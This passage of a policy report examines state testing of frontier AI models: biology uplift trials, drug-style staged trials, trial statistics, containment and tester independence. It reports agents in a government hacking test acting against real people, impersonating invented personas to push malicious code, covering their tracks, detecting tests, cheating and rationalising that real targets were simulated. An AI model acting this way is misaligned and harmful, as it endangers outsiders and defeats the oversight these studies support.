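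Separating the model's effect on the results from the budget's would require testing Mythos and an older model on the same code with the same budget. Legislators would want that comparison when deciding whether to restrict Mythos, but they might not need it when deciding whether to pay for faster repairs, because the flaws were real whichever model found them.

Epoch AI also explains why some experts had thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some were using results from an early version of the model, and several of the benchmarks had become too easy for both models to show a difference. A policymaker who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed the jump.

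AISI has since made its targets harder, but some of the strongest evidence about real systems came from the hacking incidents of 2026, because their targets were real.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

Biology has the widest gap between how well models answer questions and what people can do with their help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

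*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, the largest trial of its kind when it was published. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

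Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further before they got stuck. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

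The low completion rates left the trial with little statistical power, meaning it had little chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the success rates its planners expect, which is one reason to run a small pilot first.

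An official reading these results in February 2026 could reasonably have concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not that AI made no difference. The trial was also a poor guide to the worst case, because participants had four hours of training in how to use the models and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined group with months to practise might get a lot more help. Most participants were undergraduates, so the result may not apply to trained biologists either.

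Newer models may have changed the answer as well. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from a joint project of the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analyzes the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers found that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written prompts less well. They think bad advice from the models was part of the reason for the original result, which some people had taken as proof that beginners would always be held back by a lack of laboratory skill that only practice can teach. They also think a trial with newer models could find a larger effect. Their analysis doesn't show that it would, because nobody in the original trial used those models.

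Results differ for work done at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study of biosecurity tasks that involve no physical work, in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both results could well be right, and an official who saw only one of them might expect far too much help in the laboratory or overlook how much AI can help somebody plan.

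Developers also run smaller trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices spent five hours planning how to produce a dangerous virus, using either a pre-launch version of the company's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Those who used Beam produced lower-scoring plans. This suggests that Beam added little marginal risk beyond what Kimi K3 already posed. The trial can't show whether both models help a lot, and it didn't include laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

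### Evidence from use

A model that people use a million times a day goes through more trials in a morning than most testers could ever run. Real use also involves actual defenders, bored employees and people who misread the answer. If developers could reliably spot failures, a million uses without one would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. But they miss some failures, and they count deceptions that nobody notices as successes.

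In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a systematic way to collect this sort of evidence. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would study what people do with AI systems as well as what the systems produce. They compare most current testing to a clinical trial, which shows how a drug works under controlled conditions. They want something closer to epidemiology, which follows what happens across a population over time.

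In FRAME's "testing sandbox", thousands of people would do realistic tasks remotely with commercial AI systems. They would report when they got confused, ignored the AI, corrected it or gave up. A program would run the same tasks through the same systems without any people. By comparing the two, researchers could see how much of a system's performance remains when people use it. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators, such as how much time people spend fixing the AI's mistakes and whether they come to rely on it too much.

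Schwartz and Waters give the example of a transport company deciding which parts of its routing and customer service to automate. A benchmark might show that a model plans routes accurately, but the company also needs to know whether its dispatchers notice the occasional bad route before sending a driver down it. This matters for safety policy because many safeguards depend on a person checking the AI's work, and testing the model alone can't show whether that person pays attention.

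The sandbox is still a plan, and it would only partly resemble real life. Participants would know they were in a study and would work on stand-in tasks wherever the real ones were dangerous. But a long-running panel could detect slow changes that a pre-release test would miss, such as workers losing a skill because the AI does the work for them.

Schwartz and Waters's panels would be much less useful for studying crime, because few people who want to build a weapon will join a university research panel and report honestly on what they did. A government would have to rely instead on incident reports, police investigations and developers' own records of misuse. Those records are available only after the model is in use, and they are hard to turn into rates because ten reported attacks could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

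## How trials could be staged

Drug regulators also have to wait for some of their evidence, since nobody can see how a drug affects a million people until a million people take it. They limit the danger by letting a few people take the drug first and allowing more only if the results are good enough. A state testing programme could stage its trials of AI models in a similar way.

### The four phases of a drug trial

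Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer tests it in the laboratory and on animals. In the United States, the developer then sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial, which may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

Phase 1 drug trials test what dose people can tolerate. They usually involve 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Many cancer trials use a rule called "3+3", in which doctors give three patients the same dose. If none of them has a severe reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three reacts severely. A second severe reaction at any dose ends the increases. The rule is crude, because a dose that severely harms half of all patients still has a 17 per cent chance of passing. But everyone knows before the trial begins which results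 will stop the increases.

In phase 2, researchers test whether the drug seems to work and look for common side effects, usually in up to several hundred people who have the disease. If enough of them improve to justify a bigger trial, the company moves on to phase 3, which typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients. Doctors randomly assign them to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The company can then apply for approval, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

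Phase 4 takes place after approval, often with many thousands of patients, and looks for rare or slow harms. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing among 3,000 people, so phase 3 will usually miss it. Phase 4 is the last phase, but regulators can add a warning or withdraw the drug in response to what it finds.

### An AI version

No government has adopted the scheme below, though parts of it exist.

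| Stage | Question | Who is exposed | Measure | Result that stops the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed laboratory tests | What can the model do, and what does it do without being told to? | Nobody outside the laboratory, if the seal holds | Success on dangerous tasks; unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs | An ability that the planned safeguards can't handle, or an attempt to reach a real outside system |
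| Controlled trials with human participants | How much does the model help people do harm? | A few hundred volunteers working on harmless stand-in tasks | Difference in success between people with and without the model | A rise in success above a limit fixed beforehand |
| Limited release to selected users | What goes wrong in real work? | The chosen organisations and their customers | Serious incidents per 100,000 tasks; hours a red team needs to beat the safeguards | One attack on an outsider, or more minor incidents than the plan allows |
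| Wide release with monitoring | Which rare or slow harms did the earlier stages miss? | Everybody | Incident reports and records of misuse | Harm serious enough to justify restricting or withdrawing the model |

The sealed tests come first because they are cheap and should put nobody at risk. They also show which human trials are worth running. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, an eight-week laboratory trial with hundreds of novices is unnecessary.

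The closest thing to a drug's dose is how much freedom the model has. A limited release could begin with ten organisations and a model that cannot send emails or spend money, then add users and permissions after each month without a serious incident. If 50 organisations eventually run 2,000 tasks each and none of those 100,000 tasks leads to a serious incident, the 3/*n* rule puts the incident rate below about 3 in 100,000. This estimate assumes that the organisations would notice and report any incident, and that the public will use the model in roughly the same way.

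Executive Order 14409 already includes a similar stage, in which developers and officials can choose trusted partners to receive a model early. But the order doesn't specify any result that would stop a wider release.

Company policies come closer to having stopping rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment, or even development, if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable protections. The policies also specify when to test, such as before deployment, during training and afterwards. But each company decides for itself whether it has met its own conditions.

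After a trial is stopped, the developer could repair a safeguard and repeat the stage, preferably on new tasks, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a similar worry that near-perfect scores across the industry could mean companies are training on the benchmarks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

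The comparison with drug trials works best for accidents. If a model sometimes deletes the wrong files, a trial with 50 companies will probably reveal the fault before a million companies use the model, just as a small drug trial can reveal a common side effect.

Staging AI trials like drug trials works less well for deliberate misuse. A drug is a fixed substance that acts on one body at a time, whereas criminals look for new ways to use a model. Developers choose respectable organisations for a limited release, so finding no misuse at that stage is weak evidence of what criminals will do later. Antibiotics are perhaps the nearest medical case, because bacteria evolve resistance to them. A trial that shows an antibiotic works doesn't show how long it will keep working.

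A model also has many more uses than a drug. Officials would learn almost nothing about fraud from an uplift trial on virus production. If they worried about five dangers and wanted separate results for novices and experts, they would need ten trials.

Drug trials often keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, because the knowledge could affect the result. It is harder to keep a model from working out that it is in a test. Unlike a patient having a blood test, a model might also get a better result by working out who is running the trial. AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI has also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

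The last two stages are also harder to separate for open-weight models. A developer can host the model for selected users before publishing the weights, but once the weights are public, monitoring can only record any harm, not prevent it.

### How many people an uplift trial needs

Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using only the internet, and officials want to know whether a new model would raise that to 10 per cent. They first have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they would accept a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when the model has none (the significance level) and require an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power).

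If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Both are distances along a bell curve. The part in square brackets measures how much chance affects the results, and here it is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. The squared difference between the rates is 0.0025. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group and 860 in all.

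The trial needs this many people because so few would succeed. Planners would expect about 22 successes in the group without the model and 43 in the group with it. Chance typically shifts the gap between the groups by about 1.8 percentage points, so analysts would call a gap significant only if it exceeded about 3.5 points. If the true gap were five points, the trial would find a significant gap about four times in five.

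Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent takes nearly 1,500 people in each group, and a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial around a rise from 19 to 40 per cent, which takes only about 70 people in each group, so 153 people looked like enough. A trial with groups that size would have at best about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

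A trial that finds no significant effect doesn't prove that the model is safe. If two groups of 430 people each had a 5 per cent success rate, the 95 per cent range for the model's effect would run from about minus three to plus three percentage points. That would satisfy a regulator who would accept a five-point rise, but not one who wanted to rule out a rise of more than one point. Ruling that out would take about 3,650 people in each group, even if both groups again had a 5 per cent success rate. Under approval regulation, the developer would have to pay for that larger trial or hold the model back, so the size of rise the regulator accepts could matter more than how the testers run the trial.

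### Looking at the results early

A trial with 860 people could take months, and officials will want to see results before it ends. Suppose the model has no effect, and analysts check the results five times, once after each fifth of the participants has finished. They plan to stop and announce a danger the first time a difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The chance of at least one false alarm rises with each check, to about 8 per cent with two checks, 11 per cent with three, 13 per cent with four and 14 per cent with five. With five checks, the analysts would therefore raise a false alarm nearly three times as often as the 5 per cent they would probably report. The chance would rise faster, to 1 − 0.95⁵ or about 23 per cent, if each check used entirely new data. It rises more slowly here because each check includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to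 agree.

Testers can correct for the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause by registering a plan before the trial starts. The plan sets the number of checks and a stricter standard for each one. Under a common method named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, a trial with five checks uses a significance level of about 1.6 per cent at each, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5 per cent. Another method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, makes it almost impossible to stop at the first check and uses a level of about 4 per cent at the last.

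Both methods need more people if the trial runs to the end. To keep 80 per cent power in the example, Pocock's method needs about 530 in each group and the O'Brien–Fleming rule about 445. A programme whose priority is catching a large danger quickly might still choose Pocock's method, because stopping early is easier with it.

A developer has the opposite temptation, to stop a trial while the groups still look alike, or to run several small trials and publish the most reassuring one. If developers had to register every trial before starting it, outsiders could see which results were never published. The plan should also specify which outcome counts, because testers who measure five separate tasks and report any that shows an effect have nearly the same false-alarm problem as testers who check the results five times during a trial.

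Some plans would reveal too much about a dangerous task to be published in full. The testers could give such a plan to a regulator in confidence and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. When they released the plan, anyone could check that it was the original.

Testers also have to decide when to stop automated tests, because each run costs money. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is precise distorts the result much less than stopping because the estimate looks alarming.

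If a model causes actual harm during a trial, such as by attacking a real hospital, the testers should stop it immediately, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

### Starting before the model is finished

All four stages begin with a finished model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that this may be too late. It says progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development.

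Trials could start while a model is still in internal use, because companies use their models for weeks or months before the public does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A programme that tested the model just before release would have missed those weeks. An agent working inside a company may also have access to research computers and unpublished code that no customer would get.

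METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument nearly two years earlier. Crash tests suit cars because cars mainly endanger people on the road, and an unsold car in a factory endangers almost nobody. An unreleased AI model can still harm outsiders if a spy steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals its developers never intended. Training is also hard to undo. Even after a company takes a model off sale, thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

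METR still considers testing before release necessary. It wants companies to forecast dangerous abilities before training, so that they don't build a model their protections can't handle, and to test for those abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It points out that governments already require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens, long before anyone makes a product.

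This suggests adding two stages to the scheme. The first would resemble the animal studies that come before phase 1. Before a large training run, the developer would train smaller models in the same way, measure their abilities and predict those of the full-sized model. Nobody outside the developer would be exposed to the smaller models. The developer would not start the large run if the predicted abilities exceeded what its security and safeguards could handle.

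During training, testers would examine checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saves along the way, to see whether the model was developing as predicted. Only the developer's staff and anyone its computers could reach would be exposed to the model. Training would pause if a checkpoint showed a dangerous ability well ahead of the forecast. To save money, the developer could keep training while the testers worked on the copy, but then the warning might come after the model had improved further. Axios reports that some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

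*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) shows how a law could add a stage before training. Developers would first have to tell the government about planned frontier training runs, which at the time meant those using about 10^26 operations or more. Later they would also have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. The argument would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, how they would protect it from theft, and how they would test it. Eventually, developers might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments.

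Governments could enforce this by preventing any company that refused oversight from gathering enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors would check data centres for secret runs. Belfield thinks the extra burden would be small, because companies already plan such runs carefully and only a few can afford them.

Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, which is partly why Belfield wants them to use computing power as the threshold. The same delay is a weakness of his proposal, because a risk assessment written before training would rest largely on forecasts. Checkpoints give better evidence than forecasts, but they can be misleading too, because developers often wait until late in training to teach a model to use tools and carry out long tasks. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would weaken the case for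 his proposal.

Forecasts could still be useful if developers had to state them in advance. A company that predicted its model would be mediocre at hacking, and then found it was excellent, would have shown that it doesn't understand its training well enough to continue without more checks.

AISI has not asked for powers like these and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. It hopes the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards. Some rules already cover part of this period. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's code of practice require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. These rules still leave a company more freedom than needing permission to train would, because the company writes its own plan.

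### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, laboratory testing proved less sealed than the scheme assumes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some against real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

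In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

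AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the task. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

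The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute discovered it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

The incident also made the statistics unreliable, because the 43 Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Nine of the runs included unauthorised actions, but an official could not infer from this that the model misbehaves about a fifth of the time.

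*AI systems are getting more powerful*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports a similar failure at OpenAI. During a hacking test, a system running OpenAI's models found a security hole and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. A state programme can't assume that anyone its tests accidentally attack will be that well defended.

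### Isolation

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. AISI also promised to check that each task can be solved within the rules.

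Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access. It also advises them to give the agent only the permissions it needs, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. This warning is particularly important for ability tests, because the testers may have turned those safeguards off.

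A state programme would need further precautions. Testers could put copies of the software an agent needs inside the sealed network, so the agent never has to go outside for it. They should erase everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts. The person who can shut down a test should lose nothing by stopping it, because a team with a week left before a model's release has a reason to let a strange run continue.

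Isolation makes tests less realistic. A simulated internet contains only what its builders put there, and a model may detect the difference. Testers can reduce this problem by building bigger simulations, but that costs money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about them for $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. Axios published this on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents started acting against real people.

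### Who pays for the damage

People who volunteer for a drug trial agree to take a risk, and European Union law requires member states to have a system for compensating anyone the trial injures. The software maintainer in AISI's incident had not agreed to any risk. If the malicious code had got through, its victims might not have known that a government test had caused the harm.

It would also have been hard to say who owed any victims compensation. AISI designed the test and turned off the filters, while Anthropic trained the model that made most of the attempts to cause damage, so each could fairly have blamed the other. In the United States, a rule that protects the federal government from many lawsuits over officials' policy judgements might also block claims by victims of a government test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists a lack of "enforceable containment"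 and inadequate means of redress among the gaps in British policy.

A testing programme could pay victims first, without making them prove that anyone was careless, and decide afterwards how much the developer should contribute. The developer might owe a share if it had known about the harmful behaviour and failed to warn the testers. Making it pay for everything would probably backfire in a voluntary system, because no company would hand over a model with its filters off if it had to pay for any harm the testers then let the model cause.

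Victims can claim only if they know what happened to them. The programme would therefore need a duty to tell them promptly. It would also need complete logs of every run, which an independent investigator could examine. AISI did some of this voluntarily. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted other affected people and organisations. It also planned an outside review by METR.

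Malicious code in popular software could reach thousands of companies in many countries before anyone noticed, and compensating them could easily cost more than a testing institute's whole budget. The programme would need a treasury guarantee for tests that could do that much damage, or would have to run them without any connection to the outside world.

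## Who should run the tests and who should pay

A government that must compensate the victims of a failed test has a reason to play down what went wrong, much as a developer has a reason to play down a bad result. Anyone who relies on test results therefore needs to know whom the testers depend on.

### Independence from whom?

A tester can depend on a developer if the developer pays for the work, controls how much of the model the tester sees, offers the tester's staff their next jobs, or has a say in what the tester publishes. A tester can also depend on the government of the day if ministers choose and dismiss the tester's head, the tester reports to a political office, or officials can classify its findings.

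A tester can have some of these freedoms without the others. A university laboratory funded by charitable grants takes no money from OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model.

State funding mainly addresses testers' financial dependence on AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) loses no income when its findings annoy a company, but it still needs that company's consent for early access to its next model. AISI also recruits from AI companies and pays less than they do, so a researcher who may want to go back has some reason to stay on good terms with them. If AISI were barred from hiring from these companies, it would lose much of its expertise.

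Public funding doesn't guarantee that a tester can publish its results, because a company that lends a model voluntarily can ask to approve the report first. Public funding also makes the tester more dependent on the government, since ministers can cut its budget.

### Britain's 17 days without early access

In September 2026 AISI had its funding and staff but did not get early access to one new American model. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, for approved partners only. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company bypassed AISI before a release for the first time. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety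 testing body*, Kelly (2026) describes fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. However, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said the review was the policy for every new frontier model.

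Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

The American government had already gone further in June, when a directive against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

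The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its September request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have lasted longer, because Butcher writes that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the reversal.

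The security argument for the request is serious. If a model can find holes in the software of American hospitals, it makes sense to repair them before more people get the model. But that argument applies only to models that are good at hacking, and only while the repairs are being made, so it doesn't justify a rule for every frontier model. British hospitals also need time to make repairs, and AISI's early tests are one way they get a warning.

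A British law requiring OpenAI to submit its models would not have easily solved the problem, because OpenAI would then have had to choose between that law and a request from its own government. AISI got its access back through diplomacy, so it now has some reason to avoid embarrassing the US government as well as the companies.

AISI has not obviously become timid. On 23 October, 12 days after the Telegraph's report, it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an unflattering study of an Anthropic model. The researchers recreated in simulation the July test in which Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.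 The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

In the study, AISI, a laboratory inside a government department, criticised a company it depends on and also reminded readers of its own failed test. AISI (2026) also points readers to a separate analysis by Anthropic, so they can compare the two accounts. This doesn't show how AISI treats the findings it keeps private.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker in technical disputes because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. That is an advantage, but AISI may find the role hard to keep because it needs one superpower's permission to access the models.

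### The American centre stops publishing

The American centre, CAISI, doesn't depend on developers' money either, but its own government may have restricted what it publishes. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models.

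On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. PBS News carried the story as *AP sources* (2026), which describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

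Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the US agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and uses it to set national standards.

Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience gives this view some support. AISI began with a prime minister's backing. It has far more money than CAISI, and the prime minister's office listens to it. Even a fully independent testing centre would do little for policy if policymakers ignored its findings.

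But the order of events suggests that the reporting line is not the main problem. The instruction to stop publishing reportedly came in June, about five months before the news that staff were reporting to the White House. If both reports are right, being in the Commerce Department did not protect the centre from that instruction, and ending the informal arrangement would not by itself get it publishing again. AISI still publishes even though it also answers to ministers.

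A legal duty to publish would probably help more. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, and require any official who withheld one to explain the decision to a congressional committee. Congress could also give the director a fixed term. The director appointed in April lost the job within days, which would make any successor hesitate to release an unwelcome report.

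That autumn, AISI could not see some new American models before release while the September request stood, and CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. The public was therefore unlikely to get an early government assessment from either.

### Four possible testers

A tester is "captured" when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to check. Each of the main arrangements carries that risk, but the source of the risk differs.

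| Arrangement | Who pays | Expertise | Access to models | Who might capture it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laboratory | Taxpayers | Strong if it can recruit from AI companies | By consent, unless a law compels it | Ministers, and companies that can withhold models |
| Federally funded research centres | Taxpayers, mostly through defence contracts | Experience of AI and cybersecurity work, in secure buildings | Through the agencies that run the review | The agencies that sponsor them |
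| Licensed verification organisations | Developers | Depends on who enters the market | Records, staff and systems, by law | The developers that choose them and the official who licenses them |
| Auditors chosen by the developer | Developers | Good on company controls, less certain on AI | Whatever the law or contract allows | The developer |

The idea of using research centres comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), a proposal for improving Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch a mistake.

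One proposal is for the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for government sponsors under agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money and gain nothing from passing or failing a model. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

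An extra assessor takes time, which is scarce in a review of up to 30 days. The federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

The arrangement would make the assessors independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the department would choose and pay the people who check one of its own agencies. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Sponsorship by another department, such as Energy, would reduce that pressure, though the new sponsor might have less experience judging cyber work.

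The federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. A bank that gets a model early can start repairing its software before its rivals do, which gives it an advantage. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose that bank for its importance or its connections.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

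The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would have private organisations do much of the checking. The government would license these "independent verification organisations" to assess AI developers.

Only a "very large" developer would need a licensed verifier, meaning a company that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The company would choose and pay the verifier, which would judge whether its safety policies, governance and monitoring keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, both in its internal use of its models and in public releases. The verifier would therefore mostly examine how the company manages risk, whereas AISI mostly examines what a model can do.

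The verifier would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and, at the same time, to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The report would have to describe any serious limits on what the verifier saw. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether those fixes are enough.

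To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its benchmarks, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. It would also have to disclose its funding sources and audit its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The under secretary would write the detailed rules within 180 days of enactment.

The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods had become obsolete, it had seriously departed from its plan, or it had lost its independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing.

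Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising so far on frontier AI. He traces the idea to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. King thinks such a market would attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, and would keep technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated.

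King also finds gaps in the bill. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, one that had spent well over $10 billion but sold nothing would not need a verifier. It would also escape the simpler yearly audit, even though the thresholds for that are lower. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs just as dangerous.

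### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer that chooses its own verifier can choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid them to rate those securities.

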